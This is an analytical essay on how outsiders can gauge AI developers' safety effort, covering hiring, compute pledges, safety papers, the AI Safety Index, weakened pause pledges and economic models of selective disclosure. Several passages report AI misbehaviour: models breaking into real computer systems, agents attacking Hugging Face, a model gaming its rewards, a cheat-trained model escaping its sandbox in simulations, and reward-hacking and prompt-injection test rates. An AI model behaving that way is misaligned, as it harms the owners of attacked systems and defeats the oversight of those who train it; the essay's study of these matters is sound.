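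Job postings are easier to count. According to OECD's *Anthropic Hires AI Safety Experts to Prevent Catastrophic Misuse* (2026), Anthropic was hiring 32 safety and security specialists in July to prevent misuse of its models, such as for nuclear weapons development, cybercrime and fraud. A vacancy shows only what a company intends, and some of the 32 hires may have been meant to replace people who had left. The OECD's database, which summarises news with AI, filed the vacancies as a "hazard" because they suggested the models could be dangerous. The same vacancies can therefore be a sign of investment or of risk, since a company with more dangerous models would presumably need more such staff.

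Departures can reveal a cut in safety staff that a company would not announce. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee and co-author of AI 2027, told Fortune in August 2024 that OpenAI had started the year with about 30 people working on AGI safety and had about 16 left. This is one former employee's estimate, and it covers only one kind of safety work. Departures from one company may also add to another's staff. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's main AGI safety team, went to Anthropic.

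The transfer of 150 engineers is stronger evidence than a list of vacancies, because the company gave up other work to make it. Researchers also temporarily left pre-training and reinforcement learning, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before going back, and most had done so by early summer. The transfer itself was inexpensive, though. Assuming an engineer costs $500,000 a year, 150 of them for three months cost about $19 million, which is at most about 0.3 per cent of what the company spent on compute for training, research and internal use in the first half of the year. The delay to its products probably cost more. The effort was also temporary, so it is weak evidence of how many people normally work on safety.

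### Money and compute

No leading developer publishes a safety budget, but their grants to outside researchers are easier to find. OpenAI committed $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a fund that the UK AI Security Institute set up. That is about 0.02 per cent of OpenAI's $34 billion in costs for 2025. The Future of Life Institute lists a Google DeepMind fund that gives $5 million to $15 million a year.

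The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, has committed a far larger sum, $25 billion, to curing diseases and "AI resilience", but has not published how the money will be split between them. Estimates of OpenAI's support for outside safety work could therefore be $7.5 million or several billion, depending on whether they include the foundation's money and which of its spending they count as safety work.

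The best-known figure for compute comes from a pledge by OpenAI. In July 2023, in *Introducing Superalignment*, OpenAI announced a team that would work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and pledged it "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over four years. Because the pledge excluded compute secured later, it was much smaller than a fifth of OpenAI's compute, which is how many people remember it. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units by then, used 100 in the first year, and tripled its use each year after that. It would use 4,000 units over the four years. If it kept the pledge in full, the team would get 20 of them, or 0.5%.

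OpenAI apparently didn't keep its promise of computing power for its Superalignment team. Fortune's *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI* (2024), which relied on unnamed sources, reported that the company never gave the team the promised share and repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, wrote when he resigned in May 2024 that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI disbanded the team that month, less than a year after announcing it. OpenAI's public accounts of its work would not have shown the shortfall, which outsiders learned about from people who had left or spoke anonymously.

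A better pledge would set safety's share of all the compute a company uses in each period, define what counts as safety, and let someone check whether the company meets it. Anthropic's published figure for safety's share of its compute covers only a single week, so it can't show whether the share is rising or falling.

### Papers and tests

Publishing research is the easiest safety activity to count, but the totals vary greatly with the definition of safety research. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a data project at CSET, uses software to classify research worldwide. Its update *Still a drop in the bucket* found about 45,000 articles on AI safety from 2018 to 2023, about 2 per cent of AI research. Delaney, Guest and Williams of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy counted papers by hand for *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024). They included only work by Anthropic,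 Google DeepMind and OpenAI that was relevant to large-scale accidents or misuse, and found 80 papers from January 2022 to July 2024.

The AI Safety Index has the most recent count of AI companies' safety papers. The count extends a list Zach Stein-Perlman compiled for his site AI Lab Watch, and covers research that could plausibly help avert large-scale risks.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January–May 2026 |
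|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

DeepSeek, Mistral, xAI and Z.ai have none. The three leading companies published 56 such papers in 2023 and 2024, or 2.3 a month. The institute counted 2.6 a month, so the two hand counts seem to use similar criteria for which papers to include.

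At its rate for the first five months of 2026, Anthropic would publish about 19 safety papers that year, almost the same as in 2025, while its compute bill was running at about 2.4 times the previous year's rate. Its published safety research has therefore not grown as fast as the company. Its total safety research may still have done so, because Anthropic may be keeping more of it private. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that frontier companies are disclosing less in general. The counts are also small enough that one more OpenAI paper by the end of May would have raised its yearly rate from 12 to more than 14. Minor papers count as much as major ones, and Stein-Perlman's own list ended in July 2025, so part of any later change could come from a different person deciding what to include.

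Safety tests are harder to count than papers, and their timing may matter more than their number. OpenAI said in its survey response that outside testers finished their tests after the model was already in broad use inside the company. A reader of the system card could see a long list of outside tests and not realise that they came too late to affect internal use.

### How the AI Safety Index is built

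Ratings are meant to combine all this evidence. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index has 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (plans for AI that could escape human control), governance, and information sharing. The institute's staff collected public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sent each company a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the areas they knew best, deciding for themselves how much each indicator should count. The institute averaged the grades within each area, then averaged the areas for an overall score on a scale where an A is 4 and an F is 0.

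| Company | Overall score | Current harms | Information sharing | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | B- | B+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | C | B- | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | C | B- | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | D- | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 (D-) | C- | D | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 (D-) | C- | D | No |
| xAI | 0.65 (F) | F | D | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 (F) | D- | D- | No |
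| Mistral | 0.33 (F) | F | D- | No |

Every company did badly on existential safety, where the best grade was a D+.

Other ratings are narrower. The nonprofit SaferAI grades only safety frameworks, and Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index grades openness. These ratings are not independent. The AI Safety Index took its framework indicators and some of the underlying evidence from SaferAI, and its list of papers from AI Lab Watch. If they all rank Anthropic first, their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

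### Whether the ratings measure safety or publishing

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often can't tell whether a company has poor practices or just discloses little about them. It also has to assume that companies' reports are true, and it can't assess how much they spend to protect their models from theft, because they rarely disclose it.

All five companies that answered the survey scored higher than all four that didn't. If answering had nothing to do with the score, the chance of that would be 1 in 126. Answering is one of the 37 indicators, but that alone could hardly separate the two groups so completely. Companies that answer also give the graders more evidence to credit, and companies with good practices have more reason to answer. xAI had answered in the past but didn't this time, and it fell from fourth place to seventh. The drop is consistent with not answering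 lowering a grade, but the reviewers also saw no evidence of a meaningful safety team there.

Removing the grade for information sharing leaves the top four in the same order. This is weak evidence of how much disclosure matters, because most of the other grades also depend on what companies publish. The grade for current harms depends least on disclosure, since four of its nine indicators are benchmarks that outsiders can run. On that grade alone, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud move ahead of Meta, the only one of the three that has published a safety framework. The middle of the ranking therefore seems to depend quite a lot on what companies publish.

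A company's grade also depends on the choice of indicators. One of the Future of Life Institute's indicators is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement against building superintelligence. The institute lists that statement among its own projects, so a company could run careful tests and still lose credit for disagreeing with the organisation that grades it.

Later tests by the start-up Gray Swan offer a partial check on the index's ranking. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports how often models exploited loopholes to score well without doing the task. The rate was 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 50.9 per cent for xAI's Grok 4.7, which fits the ranking. Google's results fit less well. Its Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate reported, 62.8 per cent, but its Gemini 4 Argon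 was the best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads, following them only 2.3 per cent of the time.

A single grade for Google hides that difference. Gray Swan tested newer models than the index covers, and tests of released models provide little evidence about internal use or about how a company would handle a far more capable system. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns buyers that the grades don't certify how safely a model performs in production. The index is most useful as an organised collection of what companies have published. Its large gaps, such as the one between Anthropic and Mistral, probably reflect real differences in practice, but the 0.01 gap between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud is meaningless.

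### Weakened pledges

Developers' safety frameworks are public, so outsiders can compare successive versions. The Future of Life Institute compared the promises to stop development or withhold a model, and found that four leading companies had weakened theirs.

| Company | Earlier promise | Later wording |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Pause scaling or delay release whenever it can't meet its own safety procedures (2023) | Delay as needed, but only while it believes it has a significant lead (February 2026) |
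| OpenAI | Release only models rated "medium" risk or lower once safeguards are in place | Halt development at the "Critical" level until it has specified safeguards, with possible changes if a rival releases a risky system without them (April 2025) |
| Google DeepMind | "Would put on hold" development or release, later softened to "may" | No such commitment since version 3.0 |
| Meta | Stop at the "Critical" level, and don't release at "High" | Develop or release "with mitigations" |

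Anthropic argues that the danger depends on what several developers do, so stopping alone could be counterproductive. This is a serious argument, because a careful company that falls behind loses influence over the others, but it was just as true in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise. The difference by 2026 was that its models were much closer to the point where the promise would take effect. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presents the changes as the erosion of a voluntary system before governments have replaced it.

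A pledge to pause doesn't restrict a company until the company reaches the threshold, so the original pledges were weak evidence of willingness to stop. Withdrawing a pledge draws immediate criticism, and a company would be unlikely to do it if it never expected to need the freedom to continue. The withdrawals therefore suggest that the companies are less willing to stop alone and that they think they may soon have to decide whether to stop. The four cases shouldn't count as independent signs, since all the companies face the same competition and some of the new wording refers to rivals.

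Tracking whether companies keep their commitments could show improvement even as the commitments weaken, because weaker commitments are easier to keep. In the survey, Google DeepMind was the only company to say it had fully implemented its framework, which no longer contains a commitment to pause. Anthropic and Meta said they had substantially implemented theirs, and OpenAI said implementation was still in progress.

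Counting new commitments can overstate how much more developers are doing on safety. In September 2026, six companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, outside assessments and board oversight, but the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83* judges that these commitments don't go much further than what frontier developers had already promised. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, which accompanies its new policy, sets public goals for security, safeguards, alignment and policy. Such goals could be better indicators than a pledge about a distant threshold if they have dates and outsiders can see whether the company meets them.

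### The 2026 pauses

Several companies stopped some of their work in 2026, a bigger sacrifice than signing a statement. After the July incidents in which its models got into real computer systems, Anthropic paused external cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, its riskier reinforcement-learning environments. OpenAI, whose agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, began a two-week pause in reinforcement learning intended for deployment. According to its post *Path to Astra* (2026), it kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. In September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models again, and days later news broke that it had dropped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

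The cost of these pauses is hard to estimate. Anthropic spent at least $230 million a week on compute for training, research and internal use in the first half of the year. If its pause had left a tenth of that compute idle, it would have wasted about $23 million a week. But Anthropic could have given the chips other work, so the main effect was probably delay. At its recent pace, even a complete stop of three weeks would have set the company back only about 1.7 points on the capabilities index. Outsiders could not detect a difference that small, because the estimate for a single model can have an interval of about seven points. In October, METR still found that Anthropic's progress had sped up.

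Another interpretation is that the pauses reflect incidents more than investment in safety. A company whose model has just broken into someone else's computers has to fix the problem, reassure customers and satisfy regulators, whatever it thinks about safety. Ranking companies by the length of their pauses could even reverse the true order, since the company with the worst problem may need the longest pause.

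Anthropic's actions before July are better evidence. In February it discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview because the model had begun to game its rewards. The month-long freeze and the transfer of engineers followed in the spring. Suppose a company that invests heavily in safety has a 30 per cent chance of discarding training over early signs like these, and one that invests little has a 5 per cent chance. Discarding the training would then multiply the odds that a company invests heavily by six. If the chances of pausing after a public break-in are 90 and 70 per cent, a pause would multiply those odds by only about 1.3. These numbers are invented, but the second ratio should be much closer to 1 because almost any company would react to a public break-in.

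Even Anthropic's earlier safety steps were partly repairs of its own mistakes. It had been producing training environments faster than it could check them, and it had accidentally trained some models on their own chains of thought, which could teach them to hide their reasoning. Anthropic says the repairs prevented worse problems. To test this, it deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating, and in simulations that model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems. None of the production models it put through the same simulations behaved as badly. This is unusually direct evidence that safety work changes results, but Anthropic designed and ran the test itself, and published it a month after disclosing its own incidents.

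## How selective disclosure changes what an indicator means

Anthropic decided whether to publish its experiment with the faulty training environments. If the result had been embarrassing, outsiders might never have learned about the experiment. This affects how much the published numbers should change a forecast, though it is no reason to doubt them. Selective disclosure is when a company chooses which true facts to publish according to how people will receive them. Economists have studied it since around 1980, mostly in companies that want a high share price.

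### Why silence can be bad news

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom independently proved in 1981 that, under certain conditions, a company can't hide anything by staying silent. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* illustrates this with students' grades. Suppose grade averages are spread evenly from 2.0 to 4.0, and only students with at least 3.8 disclose theirs. An employer will assume that a silent student has about 2.9, the middle of the remaining range. Everyone between 2.9 and 3.8 would now do better by disclosing. Once they do, the expected grade of a silent student falls to 2.45, so students above that start disclosing too. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only the worst student has nothing to gain by disclosing.

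If outsiders value each silent company at the average for all silent companies, any company that is better than that average would gain by disclosing. Unless the silent companies are identical, at least one is better than average, so they won't all stay silent.

If every AI developer ran the same cybersecurity test and customers wanted high scores, customers should assume that any company that didn't publish its score had done about as badly as possible.

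Teaching slides from Duke University (2025) list two of the assumptions behind this result. The first is that the company always has the information and the market knows it does. The second is that disclosure costs nothing. The company must also be able to prove what it discloses, and its audiences must agree on which results are good and respond to every improvement. Most of these assumptions can fail for AI developers.

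### A company that may have nothing to report

Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) asks why managers keep quiet about facts that would change their company's share price but not its future earnings. In his model, outsiders can't be sure the manager has any information, and a manager who has none can't prove it. Outsiders therefore can't tell a silent manager with bad news from one with no news. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) notes that unravelling fails for the same reason in several later models.

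Suppose the quality of companies' models is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and there is a 75 per cent chance that a company has run a test that reveals it. Let T be the quality that outsiders expect of a silent company. A company publishes any result of at least T and withholds anything lower. The silent companies are then the 25 per cent with no result, whose average quality is 0.5, and those with results below T, whose average is T/2. T must equal the average over both groups:

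T = (0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × T × T/2) / (0.25 + 0.75 × T)

This simplifies to 3T² + 2T − 1 = 0, which gives T = 1/3. Companies therefore withhold results below one third. Half of all companies are silent, and half of those are hiding a result. The published results average two thirds, although the true average is one half.

The more certain outsiders are that a company ran the test, the less it can hide:

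| Chance that a company ran the test | It withholds results below | Chance that a silent company is hiding a result |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.41 | 29% |
| 75% | 0.33 | 50% |
| 90% | 0.24 | 68% |
| 99% | 0.09 | 90% |

Outsiders can therefore learn something about a result from evidence that it exists. If a conference talk reveals that a silent company ran the test, outsiders should lower their estimate of its model's quality from 0.33 to 0.17, the average of the results that companies withhold.

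For AI, this makes silence about some facts much more ambiguous than silence about others. A developer knows roughly how much compute it used, because it had to schedule the chips and pay for them, so ignorance doesn't explain silence about compute. But it may not know how often its staff would catch an AI system sabotaging their research, because measuring that takes a special experiment. Silence about sabotage could therefore mean that the result was bad or that the developer never ran the experiment.

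### When disclosure is expensive

In Robert Verrecchia's 1983 model, everyone knows that the company has the information, but publishing it has a cost, such as helping a rival. Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the cost is c. A company at the threshold T is valued at T − c if it publishes and at T/2, the average for silent companies, if it doesn't. These are equal at the threshold, so T = 2c. With a cost of 0.1, companies withhold results below 0.2. With a cost of 0.25, they withhold the lower half, and with a cost of 0.5 or more, nobody publishes. A company that stays silent may therefore have fairly good results.

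Smith thinks costs are the more likely explanation when a company clearly has the information. For example, companies often redact details from contracts they must include in their securities filings, and managers sometimes refuse to give investors amounts, locations or times.

Whether a company discloses good news also depends on what rivals would do with it. Smith explains that a company has good reason to publish news that would discourage its competitors, such as a technical advance, but may withhold news that would help them. A benchmark record can show that a developer is ahead without revealing how it got there, while rivals can copy a new training method once it is published. Outsiders should therefore expect to see more records than methods, even if companies make equal progress on both.

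*Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) combines the two explanations in a model where only the company knows its cost of disclosure. If the cost is the same for every company, the model becomes Verrecchia's. If each company's cost is either zero or infinite, it becomes Dye's, because a company with no evidence stays silent just as one with an infinite cost would.

They also show that a cost doesn't always prevent unravelling. If a silent company might be hiding a disaster, investors may value it so low that companies with merely bad results will pay to prove that their results are no worse. This may matter for AI, where the worst results could be very bad. A developer that cites modest costs as its reason for withholding safety test results has a weaker excuse if the test could have revealed a catastrophic fault.

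Real companies disclose more bad news than the simpler models predict. Bertomeu and colleagues tested their model on managers' earnings forecasts, which contained many negative surprises, and found that costs were high on average and varied considerably. Smith mentions that a manager might volunteer bad news to earn a reputation for being forthcoming or to avoid being sued for hiding it. An AI developer that admits a fault may be generally honest, or may have judged that admitting this particular fault would do it little harm.

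Silence is harder to interpret when it follows a fixed policy than when a company decides whether to disclose each result. Smith points out that investors aren't fooled on average, so a company facing disclosure costs would prefer to commit in advance never to disclose. If a developer decided years ago not to publish the compute behind any model, its silence about the latest one is almost no evidence of how large that model is. Silence would be much more informative from a company that had published the figure for four models in a row and then withheld it for the fifth.

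### Audiences that want opposite things

Unravelling starts with the company that has the best result, but for a dangerous capability it may be unclear which result is best. An investor may value a model that can break into well-defended computers, while a regulator may see it as a reason to intervene.

*Silence is Safest* (Philip Bond and Yao Zeng, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) explains why a company may prefer silence when its audiences respond to the same information in opposite ways. Suppose a company has a cybersecurity score out of 100. An investor's response is worth the score to the company, a regulator's is worth 100 minus the score, and the company doesn't know which response will matter. If it scored 90 and publishes, it gets 90 from the investor or 10 from the regulator. If silent companies are equally likely to have scored 90 or 10, it can stay silent and get 50 from either audience.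 A company that scored 50 gets 50 in any case, so it loses nothing by publishing.

For the company that scored 90, publishing and silence are each worth 50 on average, so it prefers silence only if it dislikes risk. Bond and Zeng show that both conditions are necessary. A company that cared only about the average could still rank its results from best to worst, and unravelling would follow. When both conditions hold, companies with extreme results stay silent and those in the middle disclose.

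In support, they cite some evidence from other fields that top business schools are the least likely to publicise their rankings and middling ones the most likely, and that restaurants with the best hygiene ratings also tend not to display them. For a dangerous capability, this means a missing score could come from a very weak model or a very strong one. Outsiders who took it as a sign of weakness might be wrong about the models that matter most.

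Unlike Bond and Zeng's companies, AI developers reach investors and regulators at the same time when they publish a score, so their uncertainty is about which group will react more strongly. A developer that urgently needs money might publish a score that a richer one would withhold.

The argument also changes when an audience has only a few possible responses. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) gives the example of a policymaker choosing between a few policies. Suppose safety scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and a regulator allows a release if it expects a score of at least 40. If every company stays silent, the expected score is 50 and the regulator allows every release, including the 40 per cent it would have blocked if it had seen the scores. A company that scored 95 already has permission, so it has no reason to publish and unravelling never begins. The regulator could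 prevent this by refusing to approve any release without a score.

Companies may also disclose more to avoid regulation. Suijs and Wielhouwer (2019) find that, in some cases, companies must make more informative disclosures to deter regulation when it would be cheaper. If AI developers published many more safety tests in the months before a vote on a bill, they might have begun testing more or decided to publish tests they were already running.

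### Updating on an announcement

A planner can allow for this by asking how likely a company would be to announce an event in each scenario. In the earlier example, the fast scenario has a probability of 30 per cent, and a certain sign would appear with probability 0.6 in the fast scenario and 0.2 in the slow one. Suppose the sign is now a private event, such as an AI system completing a research project without help. Outsiders learn of it only if the company announces it, and the company can prove that it happened.

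If the company announces every such event, the forecasts are still 56 per cent after an announcement and 18 per cent after silence. If it announces half of them whichever scenario is true, an announcement has probability 0.3 in the fast scenario and 0.1 in the slow one. The ratio is still 3, so an announcement still raises the forecast to 56 per cent. But silence lowers it only to 25 per cent, because the event may have happened without an announcement.

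The result changes much more if the company's openness depends on the scenario. In the fast scenario, the event would be valuable to keep secret, and announcing it might attract regulators. In the slow one, the company might be short of good news for its investors. Suppose it would announce the event 20 per cent of the time in the fast scenario and 80 per cent of the time in the slow one. The probability of an announcement is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 in the fast scenario and 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 in the slow one. An announcement therefore *lowers* the forecast to 24 per cent.

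| Share of events announced, fast / slow | Forecast after an announcement | Forecast after silence |
|---|---|---|
| 100% / 100% | 56% | 18% |
| 50% / 50% | 56% | 25% |
| 20% / 80% | 24% | 31% |
| 80% / 20% | 84% | 19% |

In the third row, the announcement counts against the fast scenario, even though the event it proves is three times as likely in that scenario. This is because the company's willingness to announce the event is also evidence, and it counts against the fast scenario more strongly than the event counts for it. A planner who considered only the event would put the forecast at 56 per cent instead of 24.

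The two pieces of evidence combine by multiplication:

ratio for the announcement = ratio for the event × (share announced if fast / share announced if slow)

In the third row this is 3 × 0.25 = 0.75. An announcement of this event favours the fast scenario only if the company would be more than a third as likely to announce it in that scenario as in the slow one. The planner therefore has to model the company's reporting rule together with the event before seeing whether the company announces it.

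Planners are usually unsure which rule a company follows. If a planner thinks the second and third rows are equally likely to describe the company in either scenario, they can average the two rows' probabilities of an announcement. The averages are 0.21 in the fast scenario and 0.13 in the slow one, so an announcement raises the forecast only to 41 per cent.

A company's past behaviour can help estimate how often it discloses events. If ten events eventually came to light through leaks, lawsuits or official filings, and the company had announced four of them at the time, its disclosure rate was roughly 40 per cent. The true rate may be lower, because some events may never have come to light. The estimate also covers only the conditions the company has faced so far. If the fast scenario would make the company more secretive, its record can't show by how much.

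### When publication stops

One of the best-known inferences from silence came from Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist who had helped discover in 1940 that uranium atoms can split spontaneously. Early in 1942 he searched foreign journals for responses to that work and found none. He also noticed that leading Western physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, though it had recently been one of the most active subjects in physics. He concluded that their governments were secretly working on a bomb, and that year he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet project.

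He was right, and his reasoning was good. Physicists who had been publishing regularly probably still had results, so Dye's explanation was unlikely. Many of them had also stopped publishing at about the same time, which suggested a common cause. But the war had moved physicists to other work, such as radar, which could also explain why they stopped. The silence was strong evidence of secrecy, but it did not prove that there was a bomb project. Soviet spies in Britain supplied independent evidence of one.

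A planner who follows AI developers could look for the same pattern. If several companies stopped publishing on one promising method but kept publishing on others, that would suggest the method had become valuable. It could also mean the method had failed, since researchers seldom write papers about failed methods. Hiring could help distinguish the two, because companies would probably keep recruiting people with experience of a method that worked.

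### When companies manage the number

Selective disclosure leaves the underlying facts unchanged, but a company may also change what it does because it knows what outsiders are measuring. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once officials use it for control, an observation now known as Goodhart's law.

Suppose careful developers pass a safety test 80 per cent of the time and careless ones 30 per cent. If half of all developers are careful, a pass raises the probability that a developer is careful to 73 per cent. A regulator then begins to reward passes, and careless developers train their models for that test until they pass it 70 per cent of the time. A pass now raises the probability only to 53 per cent, even if every developer publishes every result accurately.

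Planners should therefore treat the two problems differently. In the terms Raso and colleagues used for flood signposts, selective disclosure makes a quantity less observable, while Goodhart's law makes it less relevant. Requiring companies to publish all their results would solve selective disclosure but might worsen the other problem by giving companies more reason to improve the numbers.

*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) raises a similar concern about how AI developers show good intentions. It examines how easily a developer could send a signal without doing what the signal stands for, and how perverse incentives might change the signal's meaning. For example, a company could easily inflate its count of outside safety tests by commissioning ten short tests in place of two thorough ones.

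A measure that improves while similar, unrewarded measures stay the same is a warning sign. Planners can also keep some of their signposts and triggers private. If a company knew that a government would act when customers' share of its compute fell below 15 per cent, it could reclassify some internal work as service to customers. But if the limit is private, the company can't be expected to respect it, and the public can't check whether officials acted when they had planned to.

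### Cheap talk and costly signals

Some statements are uninformative from the start because anyone can make them. If a careful company and a careless one are equally likely to call safety their highest priority, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the claim shouldn't change anyone's mind. Economists call such statements cheap talk. Unravelling doesn't apply to them because, unlike test results, they can't be verified.

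A statement is more informative if a company would lose something by making it falsely. CSET applied this idea to AI in its 2023 brief *Decoding Intentions*, which defines costly signals as statements or actions that will harm the sender politically, reputationally or financially if it fails to follow through. The brief uses four mechanisms that Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2021) set out for relations between states. The examples below are CSET's.

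| Mechanism | When the sender pays | Example for AI | What would weaken it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks its word | A public commitment to test models | Nobody punishes a breach |
| Sunk costs | At the start | Large investments in testing facilities | The company wanted the facilities anyway |
| Instalment costs | Over time | Lasting arrangements for verifying AI systems | Outsiders can't see whether it keeps paying |
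| Reducible costs | At the start, but it can recover them through later conduct | Investment in models that people can interpret more easily | It recovers the money however it behaves |

In Quek's experiments, all four mechanisms could make a signal more credible when costs were high, and reducible costs could do so even when low. One plausible reason is that an honest sender expects to recover the money and a dishonest sender doesn't, so even a fairly small payment can distinguish them.

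Whether an action is informative depends on how its cost compares with its benefit for each kind of company. Suppose appearing cautious would earn a company lighter regulation worth $50 million. Delaying a model by three months would cost a cautious company $20 million, because it had planned more tests anyway, but it would cost a reckless one $80 million. Only the cautious company would gain by delaying, so outsiders could infer from a delay that the company is cautious. If lighter regulation were worth $100 million, both would gain by delaying, and outsiders could learn nothing from a delay.

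Outsiders must also be able to see the cost. CSET's brief treats Anthropic's decision to hold back its first Claude model until a rival had released a similar one as an instalment cost. The delay was costly only if Claude was ready and would have sold well, and outsiders had little evidence of either besides Anthropic's word. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* adds that companies may think about costs differently from governments and that some signals are unintentional. For example, a company may delay a product because it isn't ready, and outsiders may mistake the delay for restraint.

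Even a sincere promise backed by a costly signal can be a poor guide to later conduct. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider how the United States could convince other countries that it wouldn't use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. They identify two difficulties. The power at stake may grow until a sacrifice that seems large today becomes trivial, and a country's aims may change, either because new people take charge or because the same people come to want different things.

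Both difficulties also apply to companies. Breaking a safety promise might cost a developer $1 billion in lost customers. That loss would deter the developer if breaking the promise earned it $200 million, but not if it earned $20 billion. A promise about how a company will behave once it has a large lead in AI is therefore weaker evidence than the same promise about next month's release.

The "missile gap" of the late 1950s shows how far claims can mislead when they are easy to make and nobody can check them. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his country was mass-producing long-range missiles, and American intelligence forecasts allowed for hundreds of them by the early 1960s. Khrushchev wanted to deter an attack whether or not he had the missiles, so his boasts were weak evidence that he had them. But they were easy to believe because the Soviet Union had launched the first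 satellite in 1957.

The United States first recovered photographs from a spy satellite in August 1960. In September 1961, American intelligence estimated, based largely on such photographs, that the Soviet Union had 10 to 25 missile launchers. The photographs were much better evidence than Khrushchev's boasts because he couldn't choose what they showed, and because the missiles of that time needed large launch sites that were hard to hide.

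## What AI developers have disclosed and withheld

Researchers have measured how much AI developers disclose. The longest record is Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which has scored developers since 2023 on how much they publish about their main foundation model, a general-purpose model on which companies build other products. A separate study examined what companies did with test results they could keep private. The AI incidents of 2026 also show how long some bad news took to come out.

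### How the Foundation Model Transparency Index works

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores each company on 100 yes-or-no questions, such as whether it discloses the compute used in its final training run. Each sufficient disclosure earns one point. Of the questions, 34 cover what went into a model, 30 cover the model itself and 36 cover its use after release. Two researchers scored each answer separately and agreed on 89.4 per cent of them. Companies could then object or disclose more, and the average score rose by about 10 points before publication.

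A score therefore counts disclosures without weighting them by importance. Publishing terms of use earns as many points as publishing training compute, though only the compute figure would help a forecaster. A company can also earn a point by stating that it lacks a fact and naming who has it. IBM and Writer, which sell to businesses, scored 80 and 100 per cent on usage data partly by explaining what their customers don't tell them.

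| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | – | 64 | 95 |
| Writer | – | 56 | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| DeepSeek | – | – | 32 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| Alibaba | – | – | 26 |
| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 |
| Midjourney | – | – | 14 |
| xAI | – | – | 14 |
| Average of all companies scored that year | 37 | 58 | 41 |

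Much of the sharp rise and almost equally sharp fall in average transparency scores comes from changes in method. For *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), the researchers searched for public information themselves. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) kept the same questions but asked developers to submit reports. In those reports, the average developer revealed new information on 16.6 of the 100 questions. The 2024 scores therefore partly measure what companies will disclose when a university asks them directly.

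In 2025, the researchers kept only nine questions the same, wrote 55 new ones and changed the other 36, often making them stricter. A company could once earn a point for saying that its model generates text, but now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained for.

The list of companies also changed, and four newcomers, averaging 21.5 points, lowered the overall average. Among the nine companies scored in both years, the average fell only from 55 to 49, about a third of the overall drop.

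Even that figure is a poor guide to frontier developers, because large gains at IBM and Writer offset losses elsewhere. The average for Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI fell from 52 to 38, below their 2023 average of 44.5. Stricter questions probably caused some of this fall.

Companies also became less willing to take part. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74 to 30 per cent. In 2025, companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points, while those whose reports were written by the researchers averaged 25. Some of that gap reflects facts that only the company could supply. But the companies that wrote reports also scored higher on six questions about information that is public by nature, such as whether a model's weights can be downloaded (4.6 points, compared with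 3.5 for the others).

The best evidence that disclosure has declined comes from companies that disclosed a fact one year and withheld it the next. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute (6 × 10^23 FLOP) and the size of its training data (1.2 trillion tokens), but it disclosed neither for its 2025 model. OpenAI stopped naming its compute provider, though outsiders lost little information because its leaked financial accounts showed how much it paid Microsoft.

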